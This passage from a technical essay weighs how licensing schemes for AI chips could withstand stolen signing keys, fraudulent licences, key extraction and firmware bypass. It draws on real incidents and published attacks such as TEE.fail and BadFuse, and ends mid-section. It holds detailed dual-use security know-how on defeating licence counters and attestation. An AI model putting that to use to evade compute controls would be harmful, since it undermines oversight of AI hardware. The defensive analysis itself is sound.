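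The State Department noticed unusual access to its email on June 15. The next day it saw alerts from a rule it had written, and it contacted Microsoft. The rule used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra. Microsoft invalidated the key within about ten days of hearing from the department. It then investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, including an insider and a secret quantum computer, but nine months later it still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. The group had also broken into Microsoft's network in 2021, so it may have held the key for two years before anyone noticed. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing such keys that year after the manual procedure contributed to a major outage. It had no alert for old keys still in use.

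The most recent large case is eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. In October 2026, browser makers blocked eight of its keys after a compromise (The Hacker News, *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software*, 2026). The next month, eMudhra revoked eight more authorities that it had previously declared unaffected, after finding that one of its own scripts exposed private keys in a computer's memory during a transfer to an HSM (The Hacker News, *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise*, 2026). DigiNotar also underestimated its losses at first, so a compute issuer should probably assume that a theft is larger than its first investigation suggests.

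### Detecting forged compute licences

The attacks on DigiNotar and Microsoft were discovered because the false signatures affected other people, who had reason to complain. A forged compute licence has no such victim, because the forger loads it into their own chip, which may be offline in a hidden data centre. The issuer could go on signing genuine licences for years without knowing that someone else had the key.

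The simplest check is for an issuer to compare the signatures its HSM has made with the licences it has approved. This check exposed the intruder at DigiNotar. It works only if the issuer keeps the records on a separate system, and it would catch someone misusing the HSM but not someone with a copy of the key.

A public log would go further. After the DigiNotar attack, Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, under which certificate authorities submit new certificates to public logs that only allow additions. Each log arranges its entries in a hash tree, like the one an issuer could use to sign many licences at once, and signs the top hash, which would change if anyone altered an old entry. Chrome and other browsers reject certificates that lack signed receipts from logs, and website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. After the eMudhra compromise,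 the Chrome team found no rogue certificates in the logs.

A log of compute licences could work like this:

1. The issuer signs a licence and submits it to the log.
2. The log operator adds the licence to the tree, signs the new top hash, and returns the other hashes needed to recompute it.
3. The chip checks the issuer's signature, recomputes the top hash and checks the log operator's signature on it.
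4. Auditors compare the log with the issuer's approvals, and owners check the entries made in their names.

The chip's check in step 3 is essential because without it, a thief would keep forged licences out of the log. With the check, the thief must either publish every forgery or also steal the log's key. The proofs add a modest amount of data. A million chips using 18-day licences would need about 100 million licences over five years, so each proof would contain 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. Petrie's security blocks would need 3.65 trillion licences, and each proof would contain 42 hashes, or about 1.3 kilobytes. A chip with a thousand blocks would then receive 1.3 megabytes of proofs at every renewal.

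A thief who had both keys could build a private log containing the forgeries and show it only to their own chips. An offline chip can't compare that log with the public one. Designers could make this harder by requiring signatures from several independent witnesses, each of whom would sign a top hash only after checking that the new log extends the old one. But chips couldn't get new licences if too many witnesses were unavailable.

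Logging also works less well with random nonces, which don't identify a chip. A forger running 10,000 chips could log its licences under the name of an approved owner with a million chips, adding only 1% to that owner's total. Detecting the forgery would then depend on the owner noticing the extra entries. Governments might object to a public record of how many chips they run, in which case only auditors would see the log.

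The issuer could also check attested usage. If a chip's signed report includes the total work it has done, the issuer can compare this with the allowances it has granted. A chip that has run for 200 days on 180 days of licences must have had a forged one. The issuer can check licence numbers in the same way. If it has sent a chip licences up to number 31 and the chip's counter is at 34, the owner has loaded licences from somewhere else and can't wind the counter back to hide this. These checks would deter approved owners from supplementing their licences with forged ones. They would miss smuggled chips, whose owners have no reason to send reports if they can forge all their licences with a stolen key, and they would fail if an owner extracted a device key and signed false reports.

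Inspectors could look for missing chips. If 1% of a million chips had disappeared from approved sites, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Petrie suggests that regulators stop issuing licences for missing chips, but this would not stop someone who can forge licences. Inspectors would learn more from finding a smuggled chip in operation. If its licence had a valid signature but the issuer had no record of approving it, that would be strong evidence of a stolen key. However, inspectors would have to find the site first, and 10,000 chips can fit in an ordinary industrial building.

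None of these checks reliably detects a hidden data centre that runs entirely on forged licences, so an issuer has to design the scheme to limit the damage from a stolen key.

### Replacing a stolen key

Microsoft could invalidate its stolen key centrally because its own servers checked the tokens. Recovery takes longer when the check happens in products that other people control. For example, the developers of the Go programming language quickly released versions that block the eight eMudhra keys, but the block works only in applications that have since been rebuilt, according to The Hacker News' *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security Concerns* (2026).

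Nvidia has had keys for signing its own software stolen. The company confirmed an intrusion on February 23, 2022, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*. The hacking group Lapsus$ then published stolen data that included two certificates for signing software as Nvidia. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) reports that criminals were using them to sign malware within a day. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted expired certificates on drivers so that old hardware would keep working. Microsoft had reason to hesitate over blocking them, because that could also block genuine Nvidia drivers. One of the certificates has since been revoked, according to Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain*.

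Those certificates were for signing Windows software, not the firmware on Nvidia's chips. The theft is still a warning for compute licensing, which would also depend on the manufacturer's firmware-signing key.

Keys fixed in hardware are harder to replace. In April 2023 a ransomware gang attacked the computer maker MSI and later released 1.5 terabytes of its data. The files included private keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a computer's firmware as it starts. Intel stressed that the computer manufacturers had generated the keys themselves, according to Decipher's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak*. The manufacturer burns a hash of the matching public key into fuses in the chipset. The firmware security company Binarly concludes in *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) that revoking such a key can take years or be impossible by design. Two years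 after the leak, Matrosov and Pagani still found new firmware that relied on leaked Boot Guard keys (*Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, 2025).

The PKfail failure lasted longer but was easier to repair. American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to computer makers, included test versions of the master key for Secure Boot, the PC industry's start-up check. It labelled them "DO NOT TRUST" and expected its customers to replace them. Many didn't, and Binarly's *PKfail* lists almost 900 affected devices, with firmware dating from May 2012 to June 2024. Someone had posted one of the private keys publicly on GitHub, in a file protected by a four-character password.

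Computers keep this master key in rewritable memory, so manufacturers could replace it with a firmware update. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to security flaws, also points owners to a tool that replaces the key directly. The number of affected devices fell sharply after Binarly announced the problem in July 2024, and by May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found none among new releases.

If a compute issuer can replace the public key in a chip, an attacker who gains control of the replacement procedure can install their own. Petrie therefore wires the key in permanently, and avoids writing it into antifuses after manufacture, when someone could write the wrong key by accident or on purpose. But then the issuer can't replace the key after a theft. The thief's chips keep running whether or not the issuer goes on signing licences, and stopping would shut down the honest owners' chips.

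Replacing the hardware is the last resort. Keystone, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, plans to destroy 18,835 of them after hackers stole the key that proves a device is genuine, according to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026). Doing the same with a million AI chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, and the thief would not return any chips they held.

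### Spare keys and revocation fuses

Designers could avoid part of the dilemma by wiring several public keys into each chip, with a fuse for each. Burning a fuse would make the chip permanently reject the corresponding key. Nvidia's H100 already has something similar for firmware. Petrie quotes an Nvidia document that lists key revocation among the chip's start-up protections.

After a theft, the issuer would sign its next licences with a spare key and attach an order to revoke the old key by burning its fuse. The chip must not accept a revocation order signed only with the stolen key, or the thief could revoke the spares and lock the issuer out. The issuer should also store the spare private keys separately from the one in use, since they must exist from the day the chips are made and may go unused for years.

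With 18-day licences, all the honest owners' chips could switch keys in less than three weeks. A smuggler would never load the order to switch, because forged licences would keep their chips running without it. Revocation can't recover chips that the thief already controls, but it prevents the stolen key from working on chips smuggled later. If the thief had 10,000 chips out of a million, revocation would protect the other 990,000. The issuer would need attestations that the fuses had burned, because an approved owner might deliberately leave some chips on the old key.

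### Limiting what one key can unlock

Petrie recommends giving each batch of chips its own licence-signing key. Suppose that a million chips either share one key or have 100 keys for batches of 10,000, and that thieves have a 1% chance per year of stealing any particular key. If the thefts are independent, the exposure is as follows:

| | One key | 100 batch keys |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that one stolen key can license | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
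| Chance of at least one theft in a year | 1% | 63% |
| Average number of chips newly exposed in a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chips usable with one stolen key, if a smuggler has 10,000 spread evenly across the fleet | 10,000 | 100 |
| Chips usable with one stolen key, if all 10,000 are from that key's batch | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Batch keys make the theft of a key more likely but much less serious. The average exposure stays the same, while the risk of losing control of the whole fleet at once almost disappears. Petrie's billion-dollar project might spend $300 million to steal one key, but it couldn't spend that much on each of 100 keys.

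The last row of the table shows a weakness. Chips made together are often sold together, so a smuggler who diverts one large shipment might need only one key. The manufacturer could prevent this by mixing batches before shipping. With 100 keys spread evenly through every shipment, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to steal all 100 keys to use every chip.

The assumption that thefts are independent may also be too generous. The eMudhra compromise affected eight keys at once, and a compute issuer that kept 100 keys in one HSM could lose them all together. Fewer keys are easier to protect, but each theft then affects more devices. Matrosov and Pagani describe this trade-off among computer makers, having found 154 different Secure Boot master keys in Lenovo's firmware and six in Acer's. For compute licensing, perhaps ten groups of ten keys, each group at a separate site, would be a reasonable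 compromise.

An issuer can also limit how long a stolen key is useful. An expiry date achieves little if the device checking it makes exceptions, as the Nvidia certificates show. The issuer could instead restrict each main key to a range of licence numbers, as suggested earlier for delegated working keys. This needs no clock. If a chip accepts 100 licences in its lifetime and has four public keys, it could use the first key only for licences 1 to 25, the second for 26 to 50, and so on. A thief with one of the keys could then run each chip for at most 450 days, even if the issuer never discovered the theft.

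These limits work only if the chip also caps the allowance in each licence. A 64-bit allowance field can hold up to 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> cycles, which would last 292 years at two billion cycles a second, so without a cap a single forged licence would unlock a chip for the rest of its life. With an 18-day cap, the thief would need a new licence every 18 days and would eventually run out of valid numbers.

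A cap does less to contain an intruder who can briefly use the issuer's HSM, as at DigiNotar. If licences are numbered in advance, the intruder could request all 100 licences for each of 10,000 smuggled chips. A fast HSM could produce those million signatures in 50 seconds. Random nonces prevent this just as they prevent stockpiling, provided that the security blocks limit their total stored allowance. If that limit were three days, smuggled chips would stop working within three days of the intruder losing access.

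Nonces don't protect against someone who has copied the key, and blocks that rely on them can't restrict a key to a range of licence numbers. A nonce-based scheme would depend heavily on batch keys and threshold signing.

### Genuine licences obtained by deception

Someone who can persuade the issuer to sign a licence doesn't need to steal the key. A smuggler could set up a front company, submit a false application or bribe an official. The resulting licence would be genuine, so a chip working as designed would accept it.

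Criminals already obtain software-signing certificates in this way. From May 2025, a group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest used Microsoft's own signing service to make malware look legitimate, charging customers between $5,000 and $9,000. Microsoft believes the group very likely passed its identity checks with stolen American and Canadian identities, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Takes Down Malware-Signing Service Behind Ransomware Attacks* (2026). The certificates lasted only 72 hours, but the group could keep getting new ones. Microsoft announced in May 2026 that it had disrupted the operation. It revoked more than 1,000 certificates, according to Dr. Web's *Fox Tempest* (2026).

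An attacker can also deceive the issuer's staff. In April 2026 someone contacted customer support at DigiCert, a large certificate authority, and sent a malicious file disguised as a screenshot, which gave them access to codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) reports that DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, 27 of which it tied to the attacker. Outsiders had found 11 of those 27 on malware and reported them. DigiCert found one infected computer within a day but missed a second for almost two weeks, and said it was lucky that a researcher had helped uncover the second.

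Outsiders would be less likely to help a compute issuer detect fraud, because a fraudulently obtained licence leaves nothing like signed malware for them to find. Threshold signing wouldn't necessarily help either. Five governments that rely on the same false application will all approve it, and a bribed official who prepares the list of licences may need to deceive only one office. Having several signatories would help only if each checked at least some applications itself.

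The useful checks are mostly ordinary, such as visiting sites without notice, comparing chip IDs with the manufacturer's sales records, and having different people approve an application and sign the licence. A public log would help because it would include fraudulent licences, and a manufacturer might recognise the ID of a chip it had reported stolen. Limiting the number of licences per owner would restrict what one front company could obtain.

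Smugglers would probably try to deceive the issuer before trying to steal a well-guarded key, because deception is probably easier. Deception is also easier for the issuer to stop. Once the issuer identifies a front company, it can refuse further licences. If licences last 18 days and the company has no stockpile of them, its chips will stop within 18 days.

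## Storing keys and counters inside the chip

An issuer can't stop an owner from taking a licensed chip apart, and the chip may have to store three things that the owner would like to read or change. Each needs a different kind of protection. The issuer's public key is not secret, but it must be impossible to replace. The device key, which the chip uses to sign reports about itself, must stay secret. The licence counter can be public, but it must never decrease.

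Petrie's main security block stores only the public key. Most other designs need to store at least two of the three, and no single type of memory suits all three.

| Storage | Issuer's public key | Device key | Licence counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | Good | Unsuitable, as every chip has the same contents | Unsuitable, as the contents never change |
| Fuses or antifuses | Good, if no blank field can override it | Fair, but a laboratory may be able to read it | Good, until the bits run out |
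| Flash on a separate chip | Only if the main chip checks it against a stored hash | Only if encrypted | Poor, as the owner can restore old contents |
| Battery-backed memory | Possible, but gives no advantage | Good, while the battery lasts | Only if the chip refuses to run when the memory is blank |
| Physical unclonable function | Unsuitable, as nobody can choose its value | Good | Unsuitable, as it can't count |

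### Mask ROM

Mask ROM is part of a chip's wiring. A factory prints circuits by shining light through patterned plates called masks, and the pattern determines which memory cells are 1 and which are 0. Software cannot rewrite the cells. Someone with a good enough microscope can read them, but that does no harm if the cells hold a public key.

Chips made from the same masks all have the same hard-wired data, so that data can't include a unique device key. Giving each batch of chips its own licence-signing key is also harder, because each new public key would require a new version of at least one mask. The manufacturer could instead wire in several public keys and burn a fuse to select one, but it would then have to prevent anyone from burning the wrong fuse.

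A designer who is short of permanent storage on the chip can store a hash of the public key there and keep the key itself elsewhere. AMD's server processors do this for firmware (Shen and Qin, 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*). The public key is in flash memory outside the processor, which accepts the key only if its hash matches a 48-byte value in permanent memory. For the strongest version of ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant signature method, storing a hash of this size instead of the key would reduce the permanent storage from 2,592 bytes to 48.

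### Fuses and antifuses

A fuse is a thin conducting link that a burst of current breaks. An antifuse is a thin insulating layer that conducts once a high voltage pierces it. The manufacturer can write both after making the chip, so each chip can have its own contents. A bit can change from 0 to 1 but not back.

This gives a stored hash some protection even if an attacker can write to the fuses. About 192 of the 384 bits in a 48-byte hash are already 1 and can't be changed back to 0. The attacker would need a public key whose hash has a 1 in all of those positions, and finding one would take about 2<sup>192</sup> attempts.

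If a key field ships blank and writable, the chip's owner may be able to fill it. Shen and Qin found an undocumented field in AMD's third-generation EPYC processors, called Milan, that holds the hash of a substitute public key. If the field contains anything, the processor trusts the substitute instead of AMD's key. AMD had shipped the chips with the field blank and writable, so the researchers could make a processor trust their own key. An equivalent field for a licence issuer's key would let owners sign their own licences. The designer should leave such a field out, or the factory should lock it permanently before the chip ships.

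An attacker may also be able to read secrets stored in fuses. A broken fuse can be visible under a microscope. Manufacturers often recommend antifuses because a pierced one is much harder to see. But in January 2025 the security company IOActive announced that it had used a focused ion beam to read antifuse bits in the RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. The features of an AI chip are far smaller and harder to reach, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but designers can't assume antifuses are unreadable.

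A counter is also hard to protect against fuse errors. Fuses occasionally fail or change with age, so manufacturers add check bits that let the chip correct errors. Milan can store five check bits for every eight bits of data. A counter can't easily use check bits, because some of them would have to go from 1 back to 0 as the count rose. The chip could instead burn three fuses for each licence and take a majority vote, as AMD does for important settings, but a chip with 100 spare fuses could then record only 33 licences.

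### Flash and battery-backed memory

Flash memory stores each bit as electric charge trapped in an insulated cell. It keeps its contents without power, and the chip can rewrite it many thousands of times. Factories generally don't offer flash in the processes they use for the most advanced chips, so an AI chip's flash would be a separate part on the circuit board, where the owner can reach it.

Encrypting or signing the contents of the flash doesn't stop the owner from restoring an old copy. Adding an on-chip fuse counter helps only if the chip burns a fuse every time it saves. If it burned one fuse per licence but saved the remaining allowance in flash every hour, the owner could copy the flash just after loading a licence, restore that copy whenever the allowance ran low, and never need another licence.

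Battery-backed memory, by contrast, loses everything when its power is cut. Payment terminals and many HSMs use it for keys. A small battery powers the memory, and sensors cut the power or overwrite the memory if someone opens the case. An attacker might find a way past the sensors. In 2008 researchers at Cambridge tapped card data in two popular payment terminals without setting off the tamper sensors, using a bent paper clip in one of them. An attacker might also cool the memory so that its contents survive for a while without power. Memory that has held the same key for years can also retain a faint imprint of it, which designers prevent by regularly inverting the stored bits.

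For compute licensing, battery-backed memory would suit a device key or a remaining allowance, since an attacker gains nothing by erasing either. It would be dangerous for a record of used licences unless the chip stopped working when the record was blank. Either way, a flat battery could disable an honest owner's chip, and an issuer with a million chips would see this happen often.

### Physical unclonable functions

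A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between chips. The most common kind uses ordinary memory cells. When the chip powers on, each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on which of its transistors is slightly stronger. The pattern across thousands of cells is different on every chip and roughly the same each time the chip starts. It cannot be read while the power is off.

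A key must be exactly the same every time, but the cells start up only roughly the same way. At the factory, the chip assigns a group of cells to each bit of the key and records which cells disagree with that bit. At every later start, it inverts the values of those cells and takes a majority vote within each group. The table shows how often a 256-bit key would come out wrong if each cell had a 10% chance of starting up differently. Commercial designs use more efficient error-correcting codes.

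| Cells per key bit | Total cells | Chance that the key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,792 | 50% |
| 15 | 3,840 | 0.9% |
| 31 | 7,936 | 1 in 570,000 |

The record of disagreements can be public if the cells are equally likely to be 0 or 1. If they tend towards 1, a key bit that disagrees with few of its cells is probably also a 1, so the record reveals part of the key.

Despite their name, physically unclonable functions (PUFs) can be cloned. In 2013, researchers in Berlin read the start-up pattern of one chip's memory cells and used a focused ion beam to give another chip the same pattern. Another type of PUF, meant for identifying chips, gives a different response to each of a huge number of challenges. In 2010, researchers showed that a program could learn to predict the responses of common versions after seeing a few thousand examples. A PUF protects a key only until the chip starts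 using it. After that, the key is in ordinary circuits, where anyone who can run their own code on the chip may be able to read it.

A PUF of this kind identifies the chip but doesn't detect tampering, because the memory cells usually start up in the same pattern even after an attacker removes the packaging. Some enclosures instead form the key from their own physical properties. In 2006 researchers at Philips described a coating filled with random particles, above sensors that measure its electrical capacitance at many points. German researchers later built an envelope of fine electrodes that does the same for a whole circuit board. The chip calculates the key from the measurements each time it starts. Drilling a hole changes the measurements and destroys the key, so the enclosure doesn't need a battery or an alarm to do this.

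Such an enclosure would have to work for years around a processor that gives off hundreds of watts of heat, and rough handling could destroy the key in an honest owner's chip. Losing that key also wouldn't stop the chip from checking licences with a public key and running under them. Opening the enclosure would disable the chip only if something essential depended on the lost key, such as firmware encrypted with it.

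### How device keys get into chips

A manufacturer can generate a device key on its own computers and write it into the chip, or the chip can generate the key itself and reveal only the public half. The manufacturer then signs a certificate that links the public half to the chip's ID. Nvidia's recent AI chips have an identity key fused into them, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

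If the manufacturer writes the key, anyone who controls the programming equipment or its database could keep a copy. That might include a contractor that tests or packages the chips. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe how British and American intelligence agencies broke into Gemalto, a leading SIM card maker, to copy the secret keys it was sending to phone companies. Gemalto said in 2015 that the operation had probably happened but couldn't have led to a massive theft of keys.

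A chip that generates its own key avoids this but depends on good internal software. In 2017 researchers found that security chips from Infineon had been producing key pairs whose private half outsiders could work out from the public half. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on 760,000 national identity cards.

Manufacturers of server processors generally keep the ability to recreate device keys. According to Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026), the vendor knows either the attestation key or the secret used to derive it. Users of AMD's system likewise trust AMD's manufacturing, its management of root keys and the service that distributes its certificates, according to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). Under a treaty, a government that could compel the manufacturer to hand over device keys could fabricate reports from a rival's chips, and a rival caught cheating could plausibly claim that the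 evidence was fabricated. That claim would be less plausible if the chips generated their own keys and never exported them.

The keys that sign device certificates need protection too, because a thief who had one could certify device keys for chips that don't exist. Nvidia's documentation for its network switches describes a root authority, an intermediate authority at headquarters, and, for each manufacturing facility, a separate authority that certifies the devices. If AI chips used the same structure, a theft at one factory would affect only certificates from that factory. Auditors could also compare the number of certificates each factory issued with the number of chips it shipped.

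Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a random sample of the chips. As with inspections for missing chips, a sample of 300 would probably be enough to catch a problem that affected 1% of the fleet. At $30,000 a chip, the sample would cost about $9 million. Imaging can confirm that mask ROM contains the right public key and that no extra circuit bypasses the check, but it may miss subtler changes. In 2013 researchers described how a factory could weaken a random number generator by altering the chemical treatment of some transistors without changing the visible wiring.

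Examining a finished chip cannot show whether someone at the factory kept a copy of its device key. The only evidence would come from having witnesses watch the keys being loaded and publishing records, as is done for the DNS key ceremonies, or from a design in which the private key never leaves the chip.

### Keys extracted in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent evidence on extracting device keys comes from confidential computing. This feature of server processors encrypts a customer's programs in memory so that the company running the server can't read them. The processor signs an attestation to prove that the protection is on. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

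In 2025 academic teams published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket.

In the WireTap attack, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted an SGX attestation key with an interposer that only read memory traffic. They could build the interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

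Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer that redirects memory addresses. KU Leuven says the interposer costs less than 50 euros. The attack defeated Intel SGX and AMD's encryption, and Intel acknowledges that an attacker could use it against SGX attestation keys.

The third attack, TEE.fail, extended WireTap to newer servers with DDR5 memory, again using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They extracted Intel's equivalent of a device key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could approve their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked.

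All three attacks exploit the same weakness in how the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. An older version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up this variation to protect a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no update can fix the weakness on existing processors. As of 2026, Sakurai thinks it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

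Chuang and colleagues used their forged Intel reports to present a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. They then ran AI workloads with no protection while passing Nvidia's checks. Nobody in these studies extracted a key from an Nvidia chip. On AMD's newest servers, Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from a customer's program but not AMD's own attestation key, which a separate security processor protects.

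Shen and Qin obtained AMD's key another way in 2026. Their attack, BadFuse, recovers the 256-bit secret stored in a Milan processor's fuses, from which the chip derives its attestation keys. It requires control of the server's software and firmware but no special equipment. AMD had blocked software from reading the secret but not from writing to the same fuses, and write access was enough to recover it.

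AMD had tried to limit the damage from this kind of break. The chip subtracts the firmware's version number, which can be at most 255, from 255 and hashes the secret that many times. Version 11 therefore gets a value hashed 244 times, and version 10 gets one hashed 245 times. Someone who breaks version 10 can go on hashing to find the keys of older versions but can't work backwards to version 11. With the original secret, though, Shen and Qin could calculate the keys for every version, including versions AMD hasn't released.

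The manufacturers mostly don't treat these attacks as their responsibility. Intel said that physical interposers were outside the protection it offers and that it would not issue a formal vulnerability notice, though an optional integrity feature on newer processors gives some protection against Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that position for DDR5 servers. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said that it planned no mitigations.

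AMD also decided that BadFuse required no action, because it depends on an earlier flaw, MilanLaunchy. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the earlier flaw as a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021. But Shen and Qin point out that the owner of a Milan processor can still load the vulnerable old firmware. AMD's reply might reassure a customer who trusts the server's owner, but it doesn't help a licence issuer, who has to guard against the owner.

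Excluding physical attacks from the threat model makes sense for cloud computing. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts the TEE.fail attack at 15 minutes, but it also describes the armed guards and access controls that keep attackers out of large data centres. Under compute licensing, those guards would work for the owner, who is the potential attacker.

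AI chips might resist the three memory attacks better than server processors. An AI chip's main memory is in the same package as its processor, where nobody can simply plug in an interposer. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia aims to stop interposers on external connections from leaking data, and that it varies the encryption with each message. But they exclude "sophisticated physical attacks", which Petrie's billion-dollar project would use. Independent checking is difficult because Nvidia's design is proprietary and has no full public specification, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out.

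### What a stolen device key allows

An owner who extracts a device key can sign reports that the chip never made, and so hoard licences while claiming to have used them. The issuer can limit hoarding by never granting more licences than a chip could use in the time available. To hoard one 18-day licence, the owner would then have to leave the chip idle for 18 days.

Impersonation is a more serious problem. A computer in an approved data centre could answer the issuer's questions with the stolen key while the chip was in another country. Any location check that relies on a signed reply from the chip would fail in the same way. The issuer would keep approving licences for the chip, and the owner would forward them to it.

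With a stolen key, the owner could also sign requests containing a smuggled chip's nonces, which device keys are meant to prevent. If the issuer limited the licences per ID, each stolen key would support only one smuggled chip at a time. Owners could get round that limit by using keys from broken chips. If 2% of a million chips failed each year and their owners had already extracted the keys, 20,000 IDs a year would become available for smuggled chips. When a chip fails, the issuer should therefore cancel its ID and require proof of the failure. Stolen keys can't be used this way if each licence names a particular chip.

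A stolen device key is still tied to one chip. Sakurai notes that the vendor's certificate links the key to that chip's ID, so a verifier can refuse the chip without affecting others. Sakurai also proposes that organisations sign the IDs of the machines they control, which adds about five milliseconds to each check. An owner's signature would provide little assurance under compute licensing, but an inspectorate could sign the IDs of chips it had seen in a secure building and withdraw its approval if a chip went missing.

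In a public-key design, none of this lets the owner sign new licences. In Petrie's AES variant, an owner who read the chip's own secrets could use them to make licences for the rest of the chip's life. Giving each block separate secrets would make reading them with a microscope or an ion beam very laborious. It would help much less against a flaw like the one in Milan, because if software could reach the fuses, one program could recover every secret on one chip and then on the next.

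## Enforcing licences in firmware

Keys and counters protect a chip only if something checks them before the chip starts work. In Petrie's 2024 design, firmware checks them, so a manufacturer could add licensing to existing chips through an update.

### Petrie's design, step by step

When the chip powers on, it runs secure boot, in which a small program in permanent memory reads the firmware from flash, checks the manufacturer's signature on it, and compares its version number with a minimum version stored in the chip. If either check fails, the chip doesn't start. Every later step depends on secure boot, because altered firmware could leave out the licence check.

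The firmware then looks for a licence and checks it against the issuer's public key, which is part of the firmware file. If the licence is valid, the firmware records it as used and adds its allowance to the meter. Ideally the chip would hold several licences at once, so that it could switch to the next one mid-job.

The meter then counts down as the chip works. The firmware could check it once a second without losing much accuracy. On a chip running at two billion cycles a second, an owner who gained an extra second from every 10<sup>15</sup>-cycle licence would get 0.0002% more work. Petrie is more concerned that owners might find a way to use the chip without triggering the check, and suggests tying the check to an operation that happens often and is hard to disable. One candidate is the host computer sending the chip a new batch of work. But an owner could write a program that ran for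 weeks on a single batch, so the firmware would also need a timer that can interrupt a running job.

An attacker might instead tamper with the wires that carry signals to the meter. Petrie's defence is to take several readings and check that they agree. If they don't, Petrie would make the chip discard its remaining allowance, because an attacker who only got an error message could keep trying until something worked. An honest owner would lose half a licence on average in a false alarm.

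When the meter reaches zero, the firmware halts the chip. Petrie doesn't specify how, but the firmware might refuse new work, slow the clock or hold the processor in reset. In each case the processor still works and only an instruction from the firmware stops it, so an attacker who controls the firmware can leave that instruction out.

### The hardware it needs

The table gives Petrie's list of useful hardware features, with the public evidence on whether the H100 has them.

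| Feature | Purpose | Importance | Evidence for the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Blocks altered firmware and versions without a licence check | High | Nvidia's product brief lists both |
| Permanent memory that is hard to modify | Records used licences and holds the chip's ID | High, unless the chip requests a new licence at every start | Rollback protection implies it, but the free space is unknown |
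| Attestation of the minimum firmware version and licence use | Shows the issuer that old firmware won't load and that the owner isn't hoarding licences | Medium | The chip can sign reports, but they may not include these fields |
| Redundant meters | Make tampering harder to hide | Medium | The chip has many activity counters |
| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | Reveals an attack to inspectors, or destroys the chip | Medium | Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model |

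According to the product brief, as Petrie quotes it, a "CEC device" authenticates the firmware at start-up before the processor may load it. Microchip makes a family of security controllers called CEC, so this is probably a separate part on the circuit board. If the minimum firmware version is stored there, an owner could try to intercept or replace the part, much as Werling and colleagues attacked counters in separate flash chips. A regulator would need Nvidia to say exactly where it stores the minimum version.

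Petrie's assumptions about hardware are safer for the next generation, Blackwell, but the overall assessment is the same. Nvidia's documentation for the DGX B200, a Blackwell server, describes a feature that blocks unsigned and unverified firmware. Nvidia also says that Blackwell extends confidential computing to the links between chips, but this extension doesn't stop the owner from tampering with a licence check.

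Jon Peddie Research's *Second best not good enough says China* reports that Nvidia also restricted the RTX 5090 D v2, a graphics card for the Chinese market, by locking its AI throughput in firmware. China then banned the card.

### How long it would take

Petrie's timetable allows three months for a proof of concept and six months to develop a more robust version, with deployment within a year. Circuit-based enforcement would take two to four years. Petrie thought the firmware changes would probably be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish mining from other work.

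Writing the code in six months seems plausible, but testing it against well-funded attackers could take much longer. Petrie wants outside auditors and researchers to try to break the design, because a manufacturer may care more about keeping costs low and not disturbing customers than about security. Petrie also suggests rewarding people who report flaws, with the manufacturer paying if the law allows.

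### The firmware-signing key

Someone with the manufacturer's firmware-signing key can sign firmware that ignores licences or trusts a different public key, even if the issuer's own key is secure. An approved owner who used such firmware would risk discovery, because the chip's attestation would describe a version that the manufacturer never released, but a smuggler who sends no attestations wouldn't face that risk.

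Even if nobody steals the firmware-signing key, a dishonest employee could misuse it, or the manufacturer's own government could order the company to sign unrestricted firmware. If five states shared the licence-signing key, the state where the manufacturer is based could use such an order to remove the restrictions on its own chips without asking the other four.

Requiring the other states to sign firmware too would close that gap, as the flexHEG proposal suggests. But the permanent start-up program on an existing chip can't be changed to check extra signatures. The firmware already running could check for them before installing an update, but an owner could bypass this check by writing the new version directly to the flash chip.

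### Old releases that still load

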